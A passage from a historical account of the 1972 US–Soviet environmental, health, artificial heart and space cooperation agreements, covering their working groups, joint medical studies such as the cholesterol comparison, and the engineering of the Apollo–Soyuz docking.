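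The Soviets also wanted American methods and equipment. In July 1973 Yuri Izrael, who coordinated the programme on the Soviet side, spent two weeks in the United States reviewing its progress. According to the minutes in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Memorandum for Participants in the Soviet Program* (1973), he asked to visit two American cellulose plants and raised the possibility of direct contact between Soviet and American car makers. Soviet water specialists had already asked about treating waste from oil refineries and pulp mills. The problem was pressing at home, where a cellulose plant was discharging waste into Lake Baikal.

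Scientists on both sides had the simpler motive of needing data from the other country. Satellites could be used to count missile silos, but not to obtain old weather records or measure gas in a well. The Soviet Union covered about a sixth of the world's land, so American climatologists had a large gap in their records without Soviet data. Birds that bred in the Soviet Arctic spent the winter in California. The need for data did not persuade every government, however. Train approached China several times about similar cooperation but gave up because the Chinese were not interested.

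### The text and the committee

According to Gnisci, Dobrynin accepted an almost entirely American draft at an informal lunch with Train in Washington. Delegations led by MacDonald and K. V. Ananichev, of the Soviet state committee for science and technology, then settled the wording in Moscow on 4–6 May. The draft in their *Record of Negotiations* (1972) matches the signed text almost word for word.

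The table lists the eleven areas with the negotiators' notes on what each might include. The American lead agencies come from *US-USSR Environmental Agreement*, an undated list of project leaders from the mid-1970s.

| Area | What the negotiators had in mind | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Cutting harmful emissions from industry and transport | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
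| Water pollution | Cleaning waste water; factories that reuse their water | EPA |
| Farm pollution | Fertilisers, pesticides, soil and farm waste | Department of Agriculture |
| Urban environment | Planning, transport, rubbish and noise | Department of Housing and Urban Development |
| Nature and preserves | Protecting species and ecosystems | Department of the Interior |
| Marine pollution | Keeping oil and other contaminants out of the oceans | Coast Guard; EPA |
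| Biological and genetic effects | Toxicity, genetic damage and permissible emissions | National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences |
| Climate | Carbon dioxide, ozone, dust and the Earth's reflectivity | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) |
| Earthquake prediction | How earthquakes happen and what precedes them | Geological Survey |
| Arctic ecosystems | Effects of human activity in cold regions | Council on Environmental Quality |
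| Law and administration | Measures to protect environmental quality | Council on Environmental Quality |

The agreement, reproduced in EPA's *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty* (1972), committed the two countries to exchange scientists and information, hold conferences and run joint projects. It set no limit on any pollutant, so it needed no verification, but it also gave neither country a way to make the other clean up its pollution.

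The agreement ran for five years and then renewed automatically for five more unless one side gave six months' notice to end it. Neither did, so it lasted until 23 June 1994, when the United States and Russia signed a successor that also covered natural resources (U.S. Department of State, 1994).

A joint committee approved the projects and was supposed to meet once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow. Train led the American side, first from the Council and then, from 1973, as head of the EPA, the federal pollution regulator. His counterpart was Evgeny Fedorov, director of the Soviet Hydrometeorological Service, which forecast the weather and monitored pollution. Izrael, Fedorov's deputy, handled most of the daily work and later succeeded him.

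Nixon met Train for eleven minutes on 11 September 1972, before the committee's first session. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* records reporters and a photographer coming in partway through. Nixon advised Train to see plenty of sights and to praise his hosts constantly, because he thought they had an inferiority complex. In Moscow, Train and Fedorov agreed on thirty projects and signed a twenty-page memorandum on 21 September. Train told Nixon that Soviet interest seemed strong. He complained only that the Soviets would not let reporters accompany his delegation on its trips.

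### How a project worked

Once the committee had approved a project, each country named a chairman for it. The chairmen met, usually with a small delegation, and signed a list of topics and dates. The two sides then exchanged papers and data, visited each other's laboratories, and moved on to longer stays or joint fieldwork if they found something worth doing together.

The water pollution group first met in Moscow in March 1973, under John Buckley of the EPA and Boris Shtepa, a Soviet deputy minister. Its members then split into four subgroups, on river basins, lakes, the effects of pollutants on aquatic life, and waste treatment. For the river project, they chose the Moskva and the Seversky Donets in the Soviet Union and the Delaware and the Ohio in the United States. Each country would draw up a clean-up plan for its own rivers, and specialists would then compare what it cost to reach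 a given water quality. They scheduled visits for 1973 and 1974 and a symposium for the autumn of 1975.

The lakes project compared Baikal with the Great Lakes and Lake Tahoe. The Soviet programme for an American visit in August 1973 began with three days of lectures in Moscow, including one on how waste from the cellulose plant affected the chemistry of Baikal. The scientists would then spend several days on the lake aboard a research ship, the *Vereshchagin*. Soviet officials were thus ready to discuss the plant with American specialists, though they were much less willing to do so in public. Reporters had been kept away when Train visited Baikal in 1972, and Izrael told him that the Foreign Ministry would decide whether any could join the August trip.

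The minutes of July 1973 also show that the two sides spent much of their time on money and the size of delegations. The Soviets wanted the host country to pay for visitors, but most American agencies had no legal authority to do so. Izrael complained that the EPA gave Soviet guests ten dollars a day while Americans in the Soviet Union received ten roubles, which was worth considerably more. American project leaders wanted big delegations because each subject involved several agencies. Izrael thought it unfair to exchange eight Americans for two Soviets, though he did not insist on equal numbers every time.

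The Soviets were also slow to send data. In April the Americans had sent material on sulphur oxides, soot and clean fuels to one of the air pollution groups. By July they had received no data in return and had heard nothing from the Soviet side since March. The housing department had sent thirteen packages of information on cities and did not know whether they had all arrived. The Soviets also refused to exchange scientists in the group on air pollution modelling and wanted it to study only a narrow range of pollutants. But the wildlife specialists were already exchanging laboratory reports, and the Soviet water officials had handed over documents on their laws and controls.

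### The climate working group

Before they studied climate change together, the American and Soviet governments had both paid for research into changing the weather on purpose. Soviet scientists had proposed melting Arctic ice by spreading black sand on it, and American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia between 1967 and 1972 to cause heavy rain. The EHNE encyclopedia article *From climate wars to climate change* describes how researchers in both countries turned in the early 1970s to studying how people were changing the climate by accident.

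The climate working group had projects on the atmosphere's heat balance, the effect of air pollution and the influence of the sun. Its members used different methods to predict warming. Americans such as Joseph Smagorinsky, whose NOAA laboratory at Princeton led the heat balance project, relied on computer models. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how heat, air and moisture move between them. Researchers run a model once with the present amount of carbon dioxide and again with more, and the difference between the two results is the predicted change.

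Soviet climatologists had weaker computers. Mikhail Budyko, the best known of them, instead studied warmer periods in the Earth's distant past, such as the Pliocene epoch, three to five million years ago. Traces in rocks and sediments show roughly how warm and wet different regions were then, and Budyko used this evidence as a guide to the climate of the twenty-first century. The method gave regional detail that early computer models could not provide reliably. But it assumed that regions would respond to rapid warming from fossil fuels as they had to a natural warm period, when the ice sheets and oceans had thousands of years to adjust.

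Budyko told a conference in 1971 that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet, and he was among the first scientists to say so with confidence. He expected the warming to benefit the Soviet Union by improving harvests, and in 1989 he told a conference in Hamburg that forcibly stopping it would be a "crime against humanity". The Soviet government did not want to give up oil, gas and coal, and it welcomed his forecasts but was less open about the cause. In September 1972, the month of the joint committee's first session, Kirillin mentioned rising carbon dioxide in a speech but not its source.

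The group's main joint product was *Prospects for Future Climate*, a book published in 1990 after Reagan and Gorbachev asked at one of their summits for a report on climate change. Its American and Soviet editors included Budyko and Izrael. It correctly predicted that temperatures would rise, most of all at high latitudes and in winter, and that some areas would become wetter. *Cold War Legacy of Science Cooperation Offers Hope Today* (Anisimov, Orttung and colleagues, 2020) cites the book as proof of what the agreement achieved. Anisimov and his colleagues had reasons to be generous, because they were arguing for more Arctic research with Russia and he worked at the institute where Budyko had led the climate department. Their account of the predictions is nonetheless accurate, although computer models had produced similar results without Soviet help.

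Cooperation did not bring the two methods together. By the time the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, finished its first report in 1990, the scientists who used computer models had become dominant. Oldfield (2018) finds that they effectively sidelined the Soviet group. After 1991, according to Doose (2022), Russian climatologists fell behind and became less visible internationally. Doose also explains that Americans had wanted to work with Soviet climatologists because, in the 1970s and 1980s, they were strong in general climatology, the Earth's heat balance, and the effects of climate on farming.

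### Earthquakes and wildlife

The earthquake group was one of the quickest to start. It met in California in May 1973 and agreed that each country's scientists would spend a total of forty months in the other country during the coming year. Americans were especially curious about work in Soviet Central Asia, where seismologists had reported a possible warning sign. The faster of the two kinds of wave that travel through rock seemed to slow down before some earthquakes and then recover. One explanation was that rock under strain opens tiny cracks, which slow the wave until water seeps into them. If the slowing happened regularly before earthquakes, instruments could detect it in time for a warning.

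At the Nurek reservoir in Soviet Tajikistan, joint teams also studied whether filling a deep reservoir can set off earthquakes through the weight of the water and the pressure of water seeping into the rock. Using instruments placed around the reservoir, they found three clusters of small tremors, one directly beneath it. That location is consistent with the reservoir causing earthquakes, but Central Asia has many natural ones, so seismologists also had to compare the timing of the tremors with the rise in water level.

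In 1976 American and Soviet scientists examined radon readings from around the time of a large earthquake at Gazli, Uzbekistan. Radon is a radioactive gas that escapes from rock into groundwater, and some seismologists hoped that a sudden change in its level would warn of an earthquake. The records included unusual readings before the Gazli earthquake, but a warning is much easier to pick out once the date of the earthquake is known. Later tests in California did not find the expected change in seismic wave speeds, and seismologists still cannot reliably predict earthquakes days or weeks ahead. The joint work gave both countries better earthquake records, which help in building safer dams and cities even without a forecast.

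The wildlife group was the first working group to meet. It planned to track migrating waterfowl by dyeing them on Wrangel Island in the Soviet Union and in California, so that observers along the route could recognise them. In the summer of 1973 two Soviet scientists flew to Alaska to join a marine mammal expedition on the American research ship *Alpha Helix*. The Soviet specialist expected for a study of bowhead whales did not come.

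These projects had some of the clearest practical results. The bird studies helped match Soviet breeding grounds with the American wintering grounds used by the same flocks. In November 1976 the two governments signed a separate convention to protect migratory birds and their habitats. American officials also sent musk oxen from Alaska to Wrangel Island and the Taimyr Peninsula in 1975. The species had died out in Siberia thousands of years earlier, and the herds there have since grown to thousands of animals.

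### What changed and what stayed secret

The agreement had less effect on how either country controlled pollution. In the summer of 1974, a group met in the United States to discuss bringing air and water standards closer together. In its record, the US-USSR Joint Working Committee listed topics for future work, including joint equipment tests, which could also help American firms sell to the Soviet Union. The Americans proposed exchanging figures on the cost of pollution damage to health and property, but the Soviets agreed only to consider it. The two countries never adopted common standards.

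The United States and the Soviet Union had set their standards differently from the beginning. Soviet scientists tested for small changes in the senses and the nervous system, so they often proposed stricter limits than American ones. American health researchers were keen to see these studies. But a strict limit did little if a factory manager could ignore it to meet a production target, and the joint committee had no influence over managers.

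The Soviet Union also did not quickly copy American institutions. Its officials had met EPA staff since the programme's first year, but it created a national environmental agency only in 1988. In *U.S.-USSR Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, Waxmonsky (1988), who managed the American side of the programme, described the idea as still an official rumour and warned that such an agency would need its own research staff and reliable monitoring to have any effect. He was more positive about ozone. He believed meetings between specialists had helped the two countries understand each other's positions on ozone-depleting chemicals while governments were negotiating limits on them. The United States signed the Montreal Protocol, which set those limits, in September 1987, and the Soviet Union signed it that December. Many other countries and scientists also worked on the protocol, so it is hard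 to say how much the bilateral meetings contributed.

Soviet officials disclosed pollution only when they thought it safe. In talks with Scandinavian scientists about acid rain during the 1970s, they worried about revealing the locations of power plants and resisted monitoring stations on Soviet territory. They did not admit until 1989 that nuclear waste had exploded at a weapons plant in the Urals in 1957 and contaminated a large area. Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s that Soviet whaling fleets had also reported false catches for decades. American specialists could therefore learn a good deal about Lake Baikal or the climate of Siberia but little about the country's worst pollution.

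### Real cooperation or a contest to look green

Historians disagree about how well the two governments cooperated. Anisimov and colleagues present the agreement as one of the most successful cases of American–Russian collaboration. Waxmonsky also takes a favourable view, counting about 2,200 specialists exchanged in eight years. That figure seems high for a period when exchanges had fallen sharply after the invasion of Afghanistan, and it does not show what the specialists learned. The Arctic Institute's *Environmental Détente*, however, describes scientific cooperation between the two countries as limited before the late 1980s.

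Other historians focus mainly on politics. Gnisci sees American environmental diplomacy as a way to claim moral leadership in the contest with Moscow. Macekura argues that Nixon's officials took up international environmental issues to gain support at home and revive interest in institutions after the upheavals of 1968, but that Nixon and Kissinger later lost interest. Another group thinks the rivalry itself did some good. They argue that both superpowers were more willing to sign environmental agreements because each wanted to look like the better guardian of nature, and that progress slowed after 1991 because they no longer competed for that reputation.

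The political explanations account better for why the leaders signed than for what happened afterwards. Train promoted the agreement to the White House partly for its publicity value, and the Soviet boycott of Stockholm is hard to reconcile with a deep concern for the world's environment. But Nixon's interest in environmental policy at home dropped after his re-election in November 1972, when most of the working groups had not yet met. If the programme had been only a show for voters, it should have faded then, but the specialists went on to plan years of visits. Soviet officials also passed up easy publicity by keeping American reporters away from Baikal, although they may simply have expected the reporters to write about the cellulose plant.

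The 1973 minutes show people defending their own projects, as one would expect if the agreement was creating a constituency. Eric Schneider, an EPA scientist, had drawn up twenty topics on how pollution affects marine life. Izrael worried that they would take too much of his budget. Train replied that a group making progress should not have to wait for groups that had not even met. Train also resisted moving the earthquake project to another agreement because he did not want to lose it.

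There is less evidence that this goodwill helped in other negotiations. Gnisci suggests that working together on a neutral subject could ease disputes such as the one over Vietnam. At the July review, Lee Talbot, the Council's senior scientist, made the narrower claim that the programme was already helping the two countries work together in other international talks on the environment.

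## The health and artificial heart agreements

American and Soviet officials signed the health agreement on the same day as the environmental one. By then, doctors from the two countries had been visiting each other for sixteen years.

### From polio to a joint committee

In January 1956, after a severe polio outbreak, the Soviet government asked to send specialists to the United States to study American vaccines. Roger Egeberg, the chief American designer of the health agreement, told Congress about the visit (House Committee on Science and Astronautics, *U.S.-U.S.S.R. Cooperative Agreements*, 1972). More than 12 million Soviet children received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine between 1957 and 1960, and Soviet doctors gave Albert Sabin's newer live vaccine to more than 91 million people. Egeberg described this as American help, but Americans also benefited, because the Soviet results helped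 persuade American regulators to license Sabin's vaccine. Sabin had struggled to test it in the United States, where many children had already received Salk's.

Under the general exchanges agreement, 38 American and 32 Soviet health delegations had visited the other country by 1972, and 194 scientists had gone individually. A delegation usually spent about three weeks touring hospitals and laboratories. Egeberg thought the visits were too short and had too little to do with each other. In October 1970 he handed Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, a letter proposing that the two countries choose diseases that mattered to both and plan long-term research on them.

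Petrovsky liked the idea. In February 1972, he and Elliot Richardson, the US Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, agreed by letter that the new joint committee would work on cancer, heart disease and environmental health. The committee first met in Moscow in the last week of March, two months before the summit. The research would probably have gone ahead even if Nixon had never travelled to Moscow, though perhaps with less money and attention.

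### How the committee worked

Egeberg and Dmitri Venediktov, a Soviet deputy health minister, chaired the committee. Its other members included the directors of the American institutes for cancer, heart disease and environmental health and the heads of the matching Soviet institutes. Each pair of directors met separately to choose topics. Their scientists then wrote shared protocols for selecting patients, taking measurements and recording results. Laboratories could also send each other drugs, viruses and chemicals. The committee later added work on arthritis, influenza and hepatitis, mental health and eye disease.

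Smallpox was not on the list because neither country still had the disease. The World Health Organization's campaign vaccinated people in Asia, Africa and South America, while American and Soviet scientists working under the bilateral agreement mostly studied diseases that killed or disabled their own citizens.

The American institutes wanted Soviet cancer records and the chance to work with the large monkey colony at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Frank Rauscher, who ran the cancer institute, explained that Japanese men had the highest risk of stomach cancer in the world, but that in families who moved to America the risk fell to the American level by the third generation. Something in their surroundings or diet therefore had to be a cause. Soviet records would allow more comparisons of this kind, and in June 1972 Petrovsky brought volumes of them to a meeting in France. Rauscher said American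 researchers had never been able to get such data before.

Language caused problems from the start. At the March meeting, Evgeny Chazov, a leading Soviet cardiologist, told Theodore Cooper, the director of the American heart institute, that the heart could make urine. Cooper was astonished until interpreters established that Chazov meant urea, a waste product of protein. Chazov promised to assign English-speaking scientists to American visitors, but Cooper could not promise Russian speakers in return. Translation was a partial remedy, and *Abstracts from the U.S.S.R* (Walston, 1975) introduced Soviet heart research to readers of the American journal *Circulation*.

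The fullest account of the joint studies is a US government report to Congress on fiscal years 1981 and 1982 (October 1980 to September 1982). It is in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, a folder from the files of Jack Matlock, a White House adviser on the Soviet Union. By the time of the report, the United States had cut back cooperation with the Soviet Union because of Afghanistan and Poland, but the long medical studies were still running.

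### Cholesterol in two populations

The biggest investment went into a comparison of blood lipids, the fats in the blood. Cholesterol travels in particles called lipoproteins, and Americans with more of one kind, high-density lipoprotein (HDL), had fewer heart attacks. Heart disease was also a leading cause of death in the Soviet Union, but people there differed from Americans in diet, ancestry and surroundings. Researchers wanted to know whether HDL protected Soviet citizens too.

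Soviet doctors opened lipid clinics in Moscow and Leningrad in 1974. According to Veeva's *Lipid Research Clinics Population Studies*, the clinics closely followed the protocol that North American clinics had been using since 1972. Staff measured each person's blood lipids, recorded what he had eaten in the previous 24 hours and tested his heart at rest and during exercise. The laboratories also had to check their measurements against a common standard, because otherwise researchers could mistake an equipment fault for a difference between Russians and Americans.

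Rifkind, Tamir and colleagues published some of the early comparisons in *Distribution of high density and other lipoproteins* (1979). In May 1982 the teams told a conference in Berlin that middle-aged men in the two countries differed significantly in total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides, another blood fat. Soviet men had more HDL than American men, which should have been good for their hearts. In *U.S.S.R. and U.S. nutrient intake, plasma lipids, and lipoproteins in men* (1985), Ingram, Thorn and colleagues examined whether diet and other habits were associated with these differences.

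The doctors then followed the men to see who fell ill. By 1987 they had tracked 7,815 men in Moscow and Leningrad for an average of seven and a half years, and 982 Americans for eight and a half (Los Angeles Times, 1987). High HDL went with a much lower risk of heart disease in American men, but the link was weaker in Russian men. Alcohol may be part of the reason, because drinking raises HDL. The HDL particles themselves may also have worked less well in Russian men, a possibility that *Comparative-Study of the Activity and Composition of HDL(3)* (1993) tested on blood from men in Moscow and Seattle.

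American scientists could not have done this study alone, because it required Soviet clinics to examine thousands of people by American methods for more than a decade, with the Soviet government's consent. The Americans might have learned something similar about HDL from another country with a lot of heart disease, such as Finland. But the Soviet samples were large, and the finding was useful because it showed doctors that they could not assume a result from American men applied everywhere.

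### Surgery or drugs

Another heart study compared treatments for advanced coronary disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart muscle of blood. American surgeons often bypassed the blockage with a vein from the leg. Soviet doctors relied more on drugs. The joint study covered 1,648 patients, about a third of them Soviet, in four groups:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Conventional medical treatment | Conventional medical treatment |
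| Intensively treated group | Bypass surgery | A specialised course of drugs |

The reference groups were meant to account for differences between the countries. If American patients lived longer after surgery than Soviet patients did on the special drugs, the surgery might be the reason, but the Americans might also have been healthier to begin with or had better hospitals. Those other explanations would become less likely if the two reference groups, chosen by the same rules and treated in much the same way, did equally well over the years.

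The comparison also depended on doctors reading X-rays of the heart in the same way. In 1981 American and Soviet specialists examined the same X-rays independently and largely agreed. A centre in Seattle kept all the data, and both sides sent it updates on their patients twice a year. The teams met in Moscow in the autumn of 1982 to discuss preliminary results. Follow-up was due to continue until June 1983.

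This study depended less on Soviet participation than the lipid study did. The best way to compare surgery with drugs is to assign similar patients to one or the other at random, and American hospitals were already running such trials. The reference groups could not fully make up for the lack of random assignment. The Soviets contributed experience with a treatment that American doctors did not use.

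### Microwaves and rats

As with pollutants, Soviet limits on microwave exposure were stricter than American ones, in this case by a factor of 1,000. Soviet scientists reported effects on the nervous system at levels that American scientists considered harmless. The subject was also politically awkward, because the Soviets had been beaming microwaves at the American embassy in Moscow for years.

To find out why their results differed, the two sides ran the same experiment in both countries. They exposed rats to weak microwaves over a long period and looked for changes in the animals' blood and behaviour, and both teams found some. According to the report in the Reagan Library, nobody in the United States had seen such effects at low levels before.

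In May 1982 ten American and eight Soviet scientists met to plan a stricter test of effects on the nervous system, in which both teams would use the same behavioural, electrical and chemical measurements under conditions as nearly identical as possible. They published the results in 1989. Each team had found some differences between exposed and unexposed rats, but the differences were mostly not the same, and neither team had confirmed the other's findings. The joint work therefore did not vindicate the Soviet limits, and it suggested that some of the disagreement came from unstable results rather than from a reliable effect that one country had missed.

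An American laboratory could have repeated a Soviet experiment from a published paper, but if it had found nothing, the Soviets could have blamed the equipment or the procedure. Agreeing on a procedure for both countries made that excuse harder to make. The Americans also wanted Soviet data on volunteers and on workers exposed to microwaves, since they had almost no human data of their own.

### Influenza and smaller projects

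Influenza changes constantly, and a new strain may appear in one part of the world months before it reaches another. Laboratories need samples early to decide what to put in a vaccine. American scientists sent their Soviet colleagues a strain that had appeared in China in 1980, and the Soviets recommended it as a reserve candidate for vaccines. In 1982 the Soviets found unusual H1N1 strains at home, and the two countries exchanged them. At a meeting in Alma-Ata in November 1980, the two sides also wrote guidelines for checking reports of unexpected viruses, so that a laboratory mistake would not alarm health authorities.

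The American coordinators claimed that the agreement had allowed research that would otherwise have been impossible. That seems too strong for the exchange of influenza strains, because the World Health Organization already ran an international influenza network. The claim is more plausible for closer collaboration, such as comparing the weakened viruses that each country had developed separately for live vaccines.

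A trial in juvenile arthritis had a clearer need for two countries, because the disease is uncommon and researchers in one country may take years to find enough patients. In August 1981 American and Soviet doctors began enrolling children to compare two drugs, hydroxychloroquine and penicillamine. They reported in 1986 that neither drug had done significantly better than a placebo, which gave doctors a reason to stop relying on drugs with real side effects.

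### The artificial heart

Nixon's visit to Moscow in the summer of 1974 produced a separate agreement on artificial heart research. The two countries could have done this work under the 1972 agreement, which already covered heart disease. American officials later counted the money and travel for this research together with the rest of the heart programme. This suggests the separate agreement mattered mainly as something to sign at the summit.

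An artificial heart needs a pump that does not damage blood, a compact source of power, and controls that speed up the pump when the patient climbs stairs. Soviet engineers sent a control system to the United States in July 1981, and three Soviet specialists came the next month to help test it on the bench and in animals. In return, the Americans sent materials for making heart parts. The two sides also planned to have different laboratories measure how a blood protein stuck to the same few materials, since clots can form where blood meets plastic. In May 1982 they published a joint paper in *Artificial Organs* on bench tests of American and Soviet hearts.

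None of this produced a heart that a patient could live with for years. In December 1982 a surgeon in Utah implanted the first one meant to be permanent, and the patient survived for 112 days. Michael DeBakey, a heart surgeon in Houston, had already questioned the American programme. According to a memorandum held by the National Library of Medicine, he thought engineers were trying to build a complete heart before scientists had solved the basic problems. The people discussing his doubts worried that a decision about the programme could badly upset relations with the Russians, so they suggested that a committee review it "very quietly". Diplomacy may have protected a doubtful research programme from open criticism. The memorandum is some evidence that agreements create reasons to continue, though here they had little to do with the quality of the work.

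### Who gained more

The American coordinators had to tell Congress whether each exchange was equal. The table gives their judgements and the hours that each country's visitors spent in the other in fiscal 1982.

| Field | Americans in the Soviet Union (hours) | Soviets in the United States (hours) | American judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 624 | 936 | Favoured the Soviets |
| Heart disease, including the artificial heart | 2,304 | 5,712 | Significant benefits beginning to appear; satisfactory progress on the artificial heart |
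| Environmental health | 240 | 1,056 | Minimal benefit overall; microwave work worth continuing |
| Arthritis | 0 | 840 | One very useful study; no new ones wanted |
| Influenza and hepatitis | 480 | 2,160 | Major advances |
| Eye disease | 120 | 120 | Possibly a major new treatment |
| Individual visits | 816 | 1,920 | Equal until about 1978, then favoured the Soviets |

Soviet visitors, who often came to learn, spent almost three times as many hours in the United States as Americans spent in the Soviet Union. One geneticist spent two months at a university in New York State learning to move nuclei between cells, and a virologist spent six months at a cancer centre in Boston. The American cancer institute also supplied drugs for trials in both countries, including carboplatin, a new platinum compound that later became a standard treatment. In return, it received Soviet drugs to test and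 access to the monkeys at Sukhumi.

But the exchange sometimes favoured the Americans. Mikhail Krasnov, an eye surgeon in Moscow, had worked with a Nobel Prize-winning physicist on a laser that treated glaucoma with almost no heat. The Americans built a similar laser with Soviet help and began trials. If the treatment worked, it would be simpler and cheaper than surgery.

American spending was small. The amounts for each field add up to about $842,000 in fiscal 1981 and $697,000 in 1982. Three-quarters of the 1981 money went to heart research. Nobody on the American side knew how much the Soviets were spending, so Congress could not tell whether the two countries' costs were equal.

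Earlier reviews had been more favourable. When the agreements were due for renewal in 1976, Theodore Cooper, by then the top federal health official, asked the people running the projects for their views, and all of them wanted to continue. *Renewal of US-USSR Bilateral Technical Agreements* (Scowcroft, 1976) contains the correspondence and a note from Guyford Stever, the president's science adviser. Stever found the exchanges under all the technical agreements reasonably balanced, but wanted officials reminded from time to time to insist on "a reasonable quid pro quo". GAO auditors had been more doubtful in January 1975, warning that the flow of know-how might favour the Soviet Union and might have to be justified on political grounds. However, they had examined the environment, space and science agreements, not the health agreement.

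The coordinators were judging their own projects, so their praise deserves some caution. Their criticism of the cancer and environmental health work is easier to believe, because it could have cost them money. Mary Lasker, an influential campaigner for medical research, was harsher about heart research, telling a Columbia University interviewer that the Russians had "really not contributed much in the heart". She was not a scientist, and the lipid study is a strong counterexample, although its value came more from Soviet patients and clinics than from Soviet discoveries.

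### Why health was easier to defend

An unequal exchange of medical knowledge did less harm than an unequal exchange of industrial technology. If a Soviet doctor went to Boston and learned a better way to treat cancer, no American patient was worse off. But a new alloy or computer could strengthen a rival's factories or army. American intelligence agencies reviewed the exchanges for technology with military uses and rarely found any in work on health, safety or the environment. When they did, officials cancelled or changed the activity.

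A project on polymer concrete, under the science and technology agreement, shows how hard it was to separate civilian technology from weapons. An American participant used what he learned to win a contract for building bases for the MX nuclear missile, and a Soviet engineer could have used the same knowledge in the same way. The two governments were still arguing about applied technology when they discussed a replacement for the agreement later in the 1980s. According to Stec's *U.S., Soviets Explore New Basic Science Pact*, the Soviets at first wanted access to applied technology, while the Americans wanted to keep to basic research, including the life sciences.

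Health officials also tried not to attract attention. Cooper advised in 1976 that renewing a scientific programme needed no "particular fanfare". Both governments later kept the health and artificial heart agreements going through the worst years of the 1980s. The *Agreement for Scientific Cooperation* (1988) between the American Institute of Medicine and the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences cites the 1972 agreement as part of its basis.

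Soviet doctors had told Egeberg, sometimes with tears in their eyes, that health was the neutral subject through which the two countries could keep talking. Psychiatry was an exception, because Soviet authorities were locking up dissidents in mental hospitals. American specialists did not want to lend respectability to the doctors who treated dissidents as mentally ill. The mental health group did no work in fiscal 1981 or 1982, though its American coordinators hoped to return one day to safer subjects, such as senility and depression in old age.

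## The space agreement and the Apollo–Soyuz flight

The space agreement was the only technical agreement signed in Moscow that set a date for a particular result. It committed the two governments to docking an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz in 1975, and the ships met in orbit on 17 July that year.

### From rescue to a joint flight

The two countries had made an earlier space agreement in 1962, with poor results. Soviet weather data reached the Americans late and was worse than they had expected. A joint study of space medicine came out only in 1975, largely because Soviet replies took up to two years. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter in the Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), written for Congress, puts part of the blame on secrecy, since the Soviet Union did not clearly separate its civilian space programme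 from its military one.

In 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, began sending new proposals to Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. His successful proposal was for docking equipment that would let each country rescue the other's crews. In *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the Apollo–Soyuz flight, a NASA official named Roberts pointed out a practical flaw in this idea. NASA could rescue a Soyuz crew only if the Soviets disclosed their flight plans well in advance and NASA kept an Apollo ready. But NASA could then use that Apollo to rescue its own astronauts too, and would not need a Soyuz.

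The Soviets' reasons for accepting in 1970 are uncertain. Soviet engineers may have wanted American help, since Soyuz 3 had failed to dock with an unmanned ship in 1968 and three Soyuz ships flew together in October 1969 without the docking that observers expected. A joint project could also raise Soviet prestige after the American Moon landing. Soviet writers credited better relations and talks between the leaders, but the engineers were already meeting a year and a half before the summit.

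In October 1970 Robert Gilruth, director of NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, took a small delegation to Moscow. American officials had warned the group that the Soviets would talk at length and then refuse to cooperate. But on the first morning, cosmonauts let the Americans lie in the couches of a Soyuz simulator and explained the controls.

These talks were about equipment for future spacecraft. In January 1971 George Low, then acting head of NASA, privately suggested to Keldysh that they adapt the existing Apollo and Soyuz ships instead, which would give the engineers something definite to work on. NASA also had no crewed flight scheduled between the last visit to its Skylab station in 1974 and the first test of the Space Shuttle, then planned for 1978. According to NASA, Nixon and Kissinger wanted an early mission as a visible demonstration of détente.

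For a while the two sides planned to dock Apollo with a Soviet Salyut space station. In April 1972 the Soviets asked to use a Soyuz instead, because Salyut would have needed a second docking port. Low agreed and told Kissinger that a flight in 1975 was realistic.

Diplomats left the text of the agreement until the week before the summit. On Saturday 20 May the Soviets replied to a short American draft with a much longer one, and Low worked on it at the State Department until the middle of the night. He removed a section on communications satellites because private companies ran that business in the United States. On Tuesday evening he settled the final wording by telephone from a dinner in San Diego, minutes before giving a speech. Nixon and Kosygin signed the agreement the next day.

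The summit turned an engineering study into a commitment by two heads of government, which neither space agency could easily delay. *The Partnership* contrasts the flight's fixed date with SALT, whose negotiators had no such deadline. But the comparison favors the engineers, because their task ended when the crews landed, whereas governments have to keep observing an arms limit.

### Making the ships fit

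The cabin air may have been the hardest problem. Apollo used almost pure oxygen at 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of sea-level pressure. Soyuz used ordinary air at 760 millimetres. Someone who moves quickly from high pressure to low can get the bends, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms bubbles. To avoid this, a person leaving Soyuz for Apollo would first have had to breathe pure oxygen for a long time to flush out the nitrogen.

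Apollo's structure could not take more than 414 millimetres, which ruled out a pressure midway between the two cabins. Lowering Soyuz to 414 millimetres would have increased the risk of fire. Sea-level air supplies about 160 millimetres of oxygen, or 21 per cent of the total. In a cabin at 414 millimetres, the same amount of oxygen is 39 per cent of the total (160 ÷ 414), and materials burn more easily. Fire worried the Americans most, since three astronauts had died in a burning Apollo cabin on the ground in 1967.

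The engineers solved the problem with an airlock and a smaller change to Soyuz. NASA built a docking module that Apollo carried into orbit in the space that had held the lunar module on flights to the Moon. An astronaut going to Soyuz entered the module, closed the hatch, raised the pressure to match Soyuz and opened the far hatch. On the way back he reversed the steps, so the pressure in each ship hardly changed.

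The Soviets also lowered the pressure in Soyuz to about 520 millimetres of mercury while the ships were docked. Air at 760 millimetres contains about 600 millimetres of nitrogen, more than twice Apollo's total cabin pressure. At 520 millimetres, with the same amount of oxygen, the nitrogen falls to about 360 millimetres, or 1.4 times Apollo's pressure. The crews could then move between the ships without first breathing pure oxygen for hours.

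The docking gear needed a new design because both countries had used a probe on one ship that fitted into a cone on the other. Two ships with the same part could not dock. In Moscow, Caldwell Johnson, a designer from Houston, proposed identical gear for both ships. He had been working on the idea for years, and NASA had twice rejected versions of it because the existing equipment was good enough. The Soviet docking specialist Vladimir Syromyatnikov adopted the idea, and his team developed it with the Americans.

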